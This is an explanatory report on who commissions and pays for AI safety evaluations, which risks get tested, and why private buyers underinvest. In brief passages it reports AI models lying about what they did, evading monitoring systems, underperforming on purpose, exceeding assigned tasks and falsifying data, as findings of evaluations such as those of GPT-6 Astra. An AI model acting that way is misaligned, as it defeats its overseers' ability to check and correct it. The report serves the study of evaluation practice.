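# Who commissions and selects AI safety evaluations: public funding versus private purchasers

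## What does it mean to commission an AI safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model, or a system that contains one, can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run evaluations before they release a model and publish results in a system card, the document that accompanies the release. Government institutes, nonprofit research groups and consulting firms also run them. Commissioning an evaluation means deciding that it will happen and what it will test. The commissioner may be the company that made the model, and isn't necessarily the party that pays. The commissioner's choice matters because testing takes scarce time and expertise, and dangers that nobody chooses to test for go unmeasured.

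### Evaluations and audits

Most evaluations give a model questions or tasks and score the responses. A capability test measures what the model can do in a field such as hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a format in which testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and give the model software tools to find it. The model either captures the flag or fails, so a program can score the test.

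A behaviour test measures how likely a model is to act in a certain way, regardless of its skill. Specialists call this a propensity evaluation, the term used in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a testing network of nine countries and the European Union. A tester might give the model an ordinary office task and count how often it does something it wasn't asked to do, or lies about what it did. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, such behaviour can lead a developer to disclose the problem or delay a release.

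In a safeguard test, an expert tries to get past the protections around a model. Developers make many models refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the expert asks for help with the steps of a particular crime, disguising one request after another. Some evaluators also run human uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only an existing tool such as internet search.

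*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor might check whether the developer ran the hacking tests it had promised and whether the results support its decision to release the model, whereas the capture-the-flag test only measures whether a model can break into a computer. The auditor may run evaluations, but may also read internal records or confirm a single figure, such as the amount of computing used in training.

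People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "audit" for any formal process of evaluating a model and "evaluation" for the underlying testing procedure. A promised "audit" can therefore be a check of a company's practices, a battery of tests, or both. Neither certifies that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluations to do so, and in September 2026 developers and evaluators told NPR that the science still fell far short of ensuring that systems behave as people intend.

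### The chain of decisions

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates developing a test from conducting it and interpreting the result, drawing on work by Stein and colleagues on audits in other industries. Dividing the process into smaller steps helps show who commissions what: choosing the risk, designing the test, choosing the tester, paying, granting access to the model, running the test, judging the result, publishing it and acting on it.

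The first two decisions overlap. If a commissioner chooses biological weapons, a designer must still turn that into something a model can pass or fail, for instance whether it would help a novice in biology to engineer a harmful pathogen. Thurnherr and colleagues describe how this work can involve questions from subject experts, special prompting strategies, classified data and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Each of these choices narrows the risk the commissioner named. Convenience also narrows it. NAAIMES warns that a decision to automate the grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score.

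One organization can also design an evaluation that another runs. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their private tests to outside evaluators, who would run them on many companies' models and share the results while keeping the questions secret.

Judging the results is a separate power because a score usually needs interpretation. Whether 10% is strong or weak depends on what a human expert, or last year's model, would have scored. The AI Security Institute aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, which leaves the judge less room to change the threshold afterwards.

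Publishing an evaluation involves conflicting aims. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to document their methods and uncertainties but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Someone must choose which details to withhold, and a company with trade secrets to protect will choose differently from an evaluator. After publication, the developer decides how to respond, and this decision is what makes the evaluation worthwhile. It may add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay its release. OpenAI's own account, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, credits tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with concrete improvements to its systems.

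### Paying and choosing

Knowing who paid for an evaluation does not by itself show who performed it or who made the decisions about it. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that AI companies could reasonably bear most of the cost of evaluations, since they gain most from the models, without also performing them. In other arrangements, the developer pays nothing but still makes several of the decisions about the evaluation.

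METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, is an example of the second kind. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic picks the reviewer and withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. METR reaches its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them in public. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of some of their computing, though it acknowledges, as NPR reported, that its access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

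In other cases, a third party pays for the evaluation. The charity Founders Pledge granted $200,000 to Apart Research, a nonprofit that was testing AI manipulation for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's AI Act for general-purpose models and was to use the results. A developer can also pay for tests that others design, as Anthropic offered to do in July 2024. Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reports that the company listed the subjects it wanted, including cybersecurity and social manipulation, and invited outsiders to propose the designs.

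Older assurance professions call whoever commissions the work the "engaging party", according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a summary of the international standard ISAE 3000 by the audit firm BABL AI. The engaging party may be a regulator, the company under examination or a third party, and its role is distinct from that of the practitioner who carries out the work. AI evaluation reports rarely make this distinction clear. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, and only three gave any detail on how the organisation or auditors were selected, on conflicts of interest or on contracts. Even those details tended to concern the people who supplied human comparison scores.

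### Who commissions

Developers commission evaluations most often. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classes 68% of the evaluations it traced in system cards as internal. Developers also invite outsiders to confirm the company's own claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise, according to their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. In a developer-pays model, the tested company both selects and pays the outside evaluator.

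In a public programme, a government body chooses and funds the testing. The AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office run or commission such testing.

Donor-funded evaluators get most of their money from grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, for example, lists $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Donors can also set the subject of the work. Coefficient Giving did this under its former name, Open Philanthropy, with a call for proposals on capability evaluations.

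Customers, from banks to government departments, want to know whether a model suits their own use, and they can test it themselves or hire someone to do so. Most rely on published scores for qualities they cannot check themselves, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes consumers this way. Insurers need evidence of how often AI systems cause losses, and how large those losses are, before they can price coverage.

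The table shows who usually makes each decision, though contracts vary. The last two columns are the most tentative because *Frontier AI Auditing* treats AI insurance largely as a market that better audits could open up.

| Decision | Developer commissions | Public programme commissions | Donor-funded evaluator commissions | Customer commissions | Insurer commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Developer | Government body | Evaluator, within the donor's theme | Customer | Insurer |
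| Designing the test | Developer or hired specialist | Government staff or contractor | Evaluator | Customer or hired tester | Auditor, to the insurer's standard |
| Choosing the tester | Developer | Government body | Donor, by choosing whom to fund | Customer | Insurer or insured company |
| Paying | Developer | Taxpayer | Donor | Customer | Insurer or insured company |
| Granting access | Developer | Developer, by agreement or under law | Developer, unless the public product is enough | Developer, usually through the product it sells | Insured company; developer for the underlying model |
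| Running the test | Developer or hired tester | Government staff or contractor | Evaluator | Customer or hired tester | Auditor |
| Judging the result | Developer | Government body | Evaluator | Customer | Insurer |
| Publishing | Developer | Government body, within any agreement with the developer | Evaluator, within its access terms | Customer, if anyone | Insurer, if anyone |
| Acting on it | Developer | Developer, or government where it has legal powers | Developer | Customer, by buying or declining | Insurer, by pricing or refusing cover |

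Only the developer can give a tester access to an unreleased model, so it keeps some control over access whoever commissions the evaluation, unless a law requires it to grant access. A donor-funded evaluator may make most of the decisions in the middle of the table, but at the end of the table it can do little except publish and hope that the developer responds, whereas customers and insurers can at least withhold their money.

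### Coverage and independence

These arrangements can be compared on two measures. The first is coverage, meaning what share of the possible risks evaluators test, and how thoroughly. On a fixed budget, testing more risks means testing each one less thoroughly. In 2024, the AI Security Institute planned three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days and span many areas with low confidence, a middle tier of one to two weeks with some manual work, and a top tier that can last several weeks and include full expert probing and studies with human participants. Coverage can also be incomplete within a single risk. The institute found that performance varied greatly between branches of hacking, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the rest. Coverage also depends on which risks are on the list, and a commissioner that writes its own list can easily achieve full coverage.

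Independence is the degree to which those who choose the risk, run the test, judge the result and publish it can do so without pressure from a party that has a stake in the outcome. The most obvious source of pressure is payment. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a tester who relies on repeat business from AI companies has an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Personal and institutional ties are less visible sources. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The usual concern is independence from the developer, but a public programme can also favour its government's priorities, and a grantee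 its donor's. An evaluator can also be more independent in some decisions than in others. METR, for example, has freedom over its conclusions but not over its access.

An arrangement can produce a reliable answer but test for the wrong danger, or the reverse. Suppose a government laboratory with no ties to the developer carefully measures a model's hacking skill, when the serious danger is that the model could manipulate the people who talk to it. The measurement is accurate, but it misses that danger, and a second laboratory that repeats the test will get the same result. Now suppose the developer does test for manipulation, but tries only a few clumsy prompts and reports a reassuringly low score. NAAIMES warns that an evaluation can badly misjudge a model's abilities without serious effort to draw them out. The developer has tested for the right danger but got an unreliable answer, and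 a second tester with more freedom to probe the model could expose the error.

Some tests fall between these cases because they are named for the right risk but measure something else, such as a biology quiz used to judge whether a model gives practical help in a laboratory. Evaluators call this a lack of construct validity. Better security around a test does not necessarily fix the problem. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI developers in which the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) gave reasoning and coding more weight than users' needs did. Keeping the questions and their weighting secret, which makes a benchmark harder to game, brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The researchers built the mismatch between benchmarks and needs into the simulation and offer the result as a hypothesis, so it illustrates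 the problem but does not prove it.

Choosing the wrong risks to test is probably harder to catch than running a biased test, because others can try to reproduce a biased test's score but have nothing to check if nobody commissioned the test. A company that chooses which risks to test can report every result honestly and still leave out the risk most likely to embarrass it. This is why the AI Security Institute counts freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of an outside evaluator.

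## Who commissions evaluations now, and which risks do they cover?

Developers and researchers publish evaluation results in system cards, papers and leaderboards (public tables that rank models by score), but Founders Pledge notes that the results have no common format. Anyone who wants to know which risks evaluators test for has to collect the results and count them. Three research teams have done so since 2025, each using a different source: the evaluations that developers cite in system cards, published work on AI's social effects, and the questions in popular benchmarks.

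### Evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, or about seven per card. It identifies the organisation that ran each evaluation and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations (roughly 350) themselves, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test.

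The researchers also asked whether the money behind these evaluations comes from unusually few sources. Some funders would appear more often than others even if funding were random, so the researchers compared the real pattern with a random one. The real funding was significantly more concentrated, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurring. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the concentration, but the comparison doesn't show what does. Perhaps few organisations are willing to pay for such work, or developers prefer evaluators that already have a well-known backer.

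The map includes only links that evaluators and funders disclose. It omits any payment a developer makes to a testing firm under a confidential contract, so developers may fund more of the outside work than it shows. The 68% figure also probably understates developers' influence, because a developer can decide which outsiders to invite and whether to cite their work in its card. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this influence to companies' control of data, logs and model access, which lets them largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

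### Social effects

Comparing developers' evaluations with those by outsiders can show which subjects developers neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for AI's social effects, a field where outsiders also publish a lot. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 other sources, such as peer-reviewed studies and leaderboards. Outsiders produced most of the 248, but 17 came entirely from developers and another 20 mixed a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models.

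The team scored the material on seven topics, from bias in a model's answers to the working conditions of the people who label its training data. A topic scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. Their release reports received a zero for every topic they skipped, whereas outside studies were scored only on the topics they examined. Without the zeros, the paper's tables imply an average of about 1.7 for the release reports. A large part of the gap therefore comes from topics that developers skip, and the rest from thin reporting on the topics they cover.

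| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups of people | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

The last column counts results for individual models, so a single study of ten models can add ten.

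Both developers and outsiders pay most attention to sensitive content. Bias and unequal performance are missing from about two thirds of developers' reports, but outsiders cover them often and in detail. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned labour, and the team recorded no outside results on it. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because only the developer knows how many people it hired to label data, in which countries and for which tasks. Outsiders can estimate energy use, but the estimate depends on the hardware and the data centre's location, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal the location.

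Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from about 2 in mid-2022 to about 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. Companies once published these figures, so difficulty can't be the only reason they stopped. Bias reporting also declined, though less steadily. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across all developers, however, the bias score recovered in the last quarter of the data, though that quarter covers just 11 models.

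The team interviewed ten people about the reasons, five from for-profit companies and the rest from nonprofits, universities and a civil society group. One company employee said that evaluations are often run only if they help the product win users, affect business metrics or are legally required. The same employee said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies keep quiet about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to define and measure, and partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. Some interviewees also cited a lack of staff and a lack of good tests for most of the other topics.

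The team found its interviewees through its own contacts, so its ten interviews can't establish how common each motive is, but they are consistent with the scores. Developers report most on a topic they would risk their reputation by ignoring, and have cut back their reporting on topics where publishing a result could itself cause trouble.

In the same paper, models from universities and nonprofits had more than four times the odds of a higher score on environmental costs than models from industry. Models from government organisations had the lowest overall average, 0.36 against 0.56 for industry, but there were only 11 of them. This is weak evidence against the assumption that a developer with public backing will report more about its social effects.

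Average scores for release reports also vary by company, at 1.30 for Google, 0.74 for OpenAI, 0.51 for Anthropic and zero for xAI. These scores don't measure how well the companies test for catastrophic risks, because the team left out joint evaluations with the AI Security Institute, METR and others, which cover subjects such as biological weapons.

### Severe risks in public benchmarks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The Code names four large-scale risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists capabilities a model might have, such as hacking into computers, and tendencies it might show, such as discriminating against some people. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues,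 2025) counted the questions in well-known public benchmarks that bear on the items in these lists.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the Code's 22 categories. A question could go into more than one category. To check the sorting, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for behaviour.

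More than half of the questions (104,640) tested for hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact. Another 56,249 concerned discrimination. Only 31 questions dealt with hacking, 17 with CBRN weapons and five with a model's ability to act on its own. Five categories had no questions: a model evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, carrying out AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and coming into conflict with them.

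When the team grouped the categories by risk, manipulation had 88.2% coverage, CBRN weapons 1.7%, cyberattacks 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination and discrimination. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive someone. The hallucination count is also inflated. Most of it comes from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even though the model may simply not know the subject. On a strict reading, public benchmarks cover manipulation about as poorly as the other three risks. Donors fund some of the work to fill this gap. Besides its grant to Apart Research, Founders Pledge is paying for manipulation evaluations that FAR.AI, another research organisation, is developing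 for a consortium of the EU AI Office.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the low numbers. Prandi and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks that five leading developers use and picked five whose questions seemed able to test items on the Code's lists, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions that did not appear in the developers' reports. None of the six comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the survey recorded that OpenAI and Anthropic use its biology tests. The researchers have good grounds to conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance with the Code. But they didn't count the specialised and private tests that developers use to look for dangerous capabilities, so their results don't support the suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about those capabilities.

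Some of those tests address categories that scored zero in 2025. For example, OpenAI tried to get its 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, to evade the systems that monitor it, and found that it sometimes could. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges in one test suite, about seven times the number of hacking questions in all six public benchmarks.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

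OpenAI's system card for Astra, published on 3 September 2026, shows how hard it is to sort evaluations by who commissioned them. The table lists six of the subjects on which OpenAI or outsiders tested the model. It is a selection, so the proportion of outside tests in it is not meaningful.

| Subject | Who ran the test | Who chose the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Whether good behaviour carries over to new kinds of situation | OpenAI | OpenAI |
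| Whether the model reasons about how it will be graded | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Whether its written reasoning gives away misconduct, and whether it can underperform on purpose without detection | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Skill at hacking | Irregular | OpenAI and Irregular, in a joint project |
| Whether it goes beyond its assigned task, for example by attacking a simulated software supplier | AI Security Institute | Probably the institute |
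| Whether it falsifies data | Apollo Research | Unclear |

The first two subjects come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the third from the company's separate safety overview. The table's rows on tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, are less certain because they rely on a consultancy's summary, Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

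The hacking row is the hardest to classify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's work with OpenAI on three suites of hacking tests. The largest improvement was in the FrontierCyber suite, where Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular runs these suites, which suggests that it shaped what they measure, but OpenAI had to agree to the project and grant access to the model. The work is external if classified by who ran the tests, but could reasonably be called a developer's evaluation if classified by who decided that they should happen. The total is also uncertain, because Irregular's work could be counted as one evaluation or three.

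System cards can also change after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the alignment section of a system card, which covers how far the model acts as its developer intends. The company clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and added that not observing failures doesn't prove the model will be reliable in other settings. The revision didn't change the number of tests, but it would change how much a careful reader trusts the results.

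Anthropic made different choices about testing for hacking. Two days before the Astra card, it published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and based its summary of their hacking skills on its internal tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company did not give Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release. A year earlier, Anthropic said it had given government researchers several versions of its systems, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. Anthropic still evaluates hacking, so counting the subjects it covers would show no change, even though an outside tester was no longer involved before release.

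### Depth, unpublished tests and cause

Counting evaluations gives a test that took an afternoon the same weight as one that took a month. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's comparison of system cards and related reports, shows that the time available to outside testers varies a good deal. The AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Each of these would count as an outside evaluation by a government body, but all were far shorter than the several weeks that the institute's own plans allowed for its most thorough testing.

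Readers often can't judge how thorough a developer's own tests are either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a standard for what such reports should contain. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. These models are old, and a poor report can describe a good test. But a reader who can't see how the developer ran a test has little reason to treat it as strong evidence that the risk is low.

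Sometimes a developer also relies on work it did for an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose a very low alignment risk, and it considered Opus 5 no more capable overall. This may be a sensible way to save effort, but it makes the number of new tests in a card a poor guide to how much evidence the developer has.

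Unpublished tests are missing from all three counts. Reuel and colleagues give a company that checks its model for privacy leaks but doesn't publish the results the same zero as a company that never checked. Developers also choose what to publish partly for promotion. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how press releases and company blogs have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to compare models, and how developers highlight selected benchmarks there. Some results appear only after many of a model's users have chosen it. Reuel and colleagues report, for instance, that OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 became available about a year and a half after the model's release.

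The counts are also skewed towards places with the money and staff to publish evaluations. Outside studies of social effects concentrate on American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks at twelve evaluation projects in Africa and finds that all relied on temporary resources, such as research grants or free credits from AI providers. None documented a lasting combination of dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. If nobody has tested how a model performs for speakers of a particular African language, it may be because no organisation there could afford to keep a team together, rather than because a commissioner considered the risk and rejected it.

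For similar reasons, a difference in coverage between developers and outsiders doesn't prove that the source of funding caused it. Academics may study bias because they can do so with public access to a model, and developers may report on energy because they can measure their own use. A fair comparison would need similar models and evaluators that differed only in who funded them, and none of the three counts provides one. The decline in environmental reporting is more informative. Developers commissioned that reporting throughout, so something other than who commissioned it must have changed. The interviews point to commercial and political pressure, which suggests that a developer's coverage of a risk depends on what it expects to gain or lose by publishing the result.

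## Which risks would a private buyer pay to test?

Developers tend to test where they have something to gain or lose, which fits a simple economic calculation. A test is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. A company counts only its own losses, such as lost customers or damages it has to pay, but the test's value to society includes the losses it prevents for everyone. Economists call a harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The larger the externality, the more often a test will be worth its price to society but not to the company.

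If a test costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss by *p*, a company gains from buying it when *c* is less than *p* times the company's own loss. Society gains when *c* is less than *p* times the total loss.

A test can be worth far more to society than to the developer deciding whether to buy it. Suppose a $2 million test lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage point. That is worth $100 million to society, but a developer that would bear only $1 billion of the loss gains just $1 million, so it doesn't buy the test. Suppose another $2 million test, this time of a product's reliability, lowers the chance of a $50 million product failure by 10 percentage points. The developer would bear the whole loss, so it gains $5 million and buys this test, even though the benefit to society is a twentieth of the first test's.

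These figures assume that someone acts on the result, so the 0.1 point has to combine the chance that the test finds a problem, the chance that the developer fixes it and how much the fix helps. A test can also cost much more than the tester's fee. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House, points out that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If waiting a week for the reliability result cost the developer $10 million in sales, it would turn down that test too.

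The developer may pay for testing even if it would bear only part of the losses from a disaster. In the example, it would break even on the first test if it stood to lose $2 billion, or 2% of the total. But further testing usually finds less. If another $2 million of work lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage point, society would still gain $10 million, but the developer would have to stand to lose $20 billion to break even. A private buyer may therefore pay for some testing of a catastrophic risk but stop long before more testing ceases to be worthwhile for society.

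### Losses larger than the company

The developer in the example might bear so little of the loss because it could not pay for the rest. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that this can be true of large firms as well as individuals. No developer could pay for a severe pandemic, for example. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

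Ball made the argument about AI in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, using oil spills as a comparison. Once a firm's potential liability exceeds its balance sheet, he said, its owner is "kind of disincentivised from doing anything about it". The owner will take care to avoid accidents the firm could survive, but has little reason to spend more to prevent those it couldn't. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a later version in which an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion.

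Baker thinks "little incentive" is too strong, because a company still wants to survive. He assumes that damages above $400 billion would make no further difference to a company worth that much, because it would already be bankrupt. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. Baker then assumes that each extra dollar of safety spending reduces risk by less than the one before, and calculates that the company would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The spending gap is smaller than the gap in incentives because the first dollars reduce risk the most, but the company would still leave about 22% of the original risk in place, compared with less than 2% at the best level for society.

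*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives another hypothetical case, in which a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose a basic safety programme for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. The table shows what each step up would be worth if the developer had to pay for any harm it caused, however careful it had been.

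| Step | Extra cost | Chance of the disaster | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | 2% to 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 1% to 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.5% to 0.1% | $800 million | $20 million |

Every step would benefit society far more than it costs, but the developer would stop at the basic programme. The rule just described is strict liability, which Tsalidis (2026) advocates for the most powerful AI systems in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer facing ruin has a reason to do more, since better precautions might free it from liability.

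On Ramakrishnan's figures, however, a negligence rule solves only part of the problem. With the basic programme, the developer can expect to lose $50 million, so it would pay an extra $40 million for the advanced one if a court would then excuse it completely. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one, so the developer wouldn't buy it even if doing so guaranteed that it would escape liability.

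Tests that measure how bad a disaster would be have even less private value. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release its model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either case if the disaster happened, so it would gain nothing from a test that distinguished the two releases.

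The evidence that real companies behave like this comes from outside AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes. Ball calls the research on whether liability works for such risks "pretty conflicted". The direction of the effect is well supported, but nobody can estimate the size of the gap in AI testing from a hypothetical example.

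### Results that others can use without paying

Even a developer that could pay for every harm might buy too few tests, because others can share the benefit. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits. Each company may also hold back in the hope that another will pay, which economists call free-riding.

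Some test results fit this description well. If a developer pays to discover that a common training method makes models conceal their mistakes, every rival that uses the method can benefit from reading the result. Say the study costs $6 million and is worth $2 million to each of six developers. Together they would gain $12 million, but none would buy it alone. Friedman makes the same point about tools for detecting and constraining dangerous behaviour in AI, which are hard to profit from because rivals can easily copy them after release.

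Other results are much closer to private goods. A report that one company's customer service system gives wrong refunds is useful mainly to that company. A developer can also keep a more general finding secret, but its rivals must then pay to discover the same thing or go without. Companies could instead share results within a group whose members all contribute. Economists call a resource shared this way a club good, and academic journals are an example.

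Free-riding is weaker when one party gains enough to justify paying the full cost itself. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for powerful states, and it could also apply to a developer with a very large market share. If one developer in the example stood to gain $7 million from the $6 million study, it would buy the study and the other five would benefit without paying. Where no one would gain that much, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) recommends adding public money to developers' contributions to safety research.

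Customers could reward a developer for testing more, but only if they knew about it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that companies have an incentive to under-invest in safety that consumers can't observe. Companies may also misjudge their own risks. A developer has to estimate a test's value before it knows the result, so if it wrongly believes a danger is remote, it will undervalue the test that could correct the mistake.

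### Why developers pay for some of these tests anyway

Developers test for catastrophic risks even though direct product losses alone would give them little reason to. OpenAI worked with Irregular on hundreds of hacking challenges, and developers run biological tests that mainly benefit people who may never use their models. Baker acknowledges that companies have done a good deal of safety work voluntarily. Some of their leaders and staff may want to prevent a disaster, a motive that a calculation based on product losses leaves out. Harm to outsiders can also hurt the company in several ways.

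American companies already owe a general duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never bought anything from them, as an article in Lawfare explains. Families suing OpenAI over suicides allege that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release a model before Google's. Courts have not yet established whether that is true, but the allegation shows how skipping testing can increase a company's legal exposure. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's lawyers can use the risk of a negligence claim to argue for better testing.

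Lawsuits can also damage a company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites a review of studies in which this risk deterred companies more than the money they might lose in court. A fall in the company's value may matter too. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, finds that small cyberattacks cause brief dips in share prices, while major ones can cause long declines. These figures suggest that investors may soon forget a minor incident, though they don't measure what happens to an AI developer whose model causes the attack.

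Developers also fear regulation. According to Ball, the American government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over security concerns, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of companies at the government's request. A good test result that persuaded officials to allow a wide release might be worth far more to the developer than any damages it avoided. But Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what standard a model had to meet. Until the regulator sets a standard, a developer can't know which test to buy.

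Liability can also discourage testing. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff may use the result as evidence that the developer knew, and seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. Some tests may therefore have negative value to the developer, because it would rather not know the result, or at least not have a record of knowing it.

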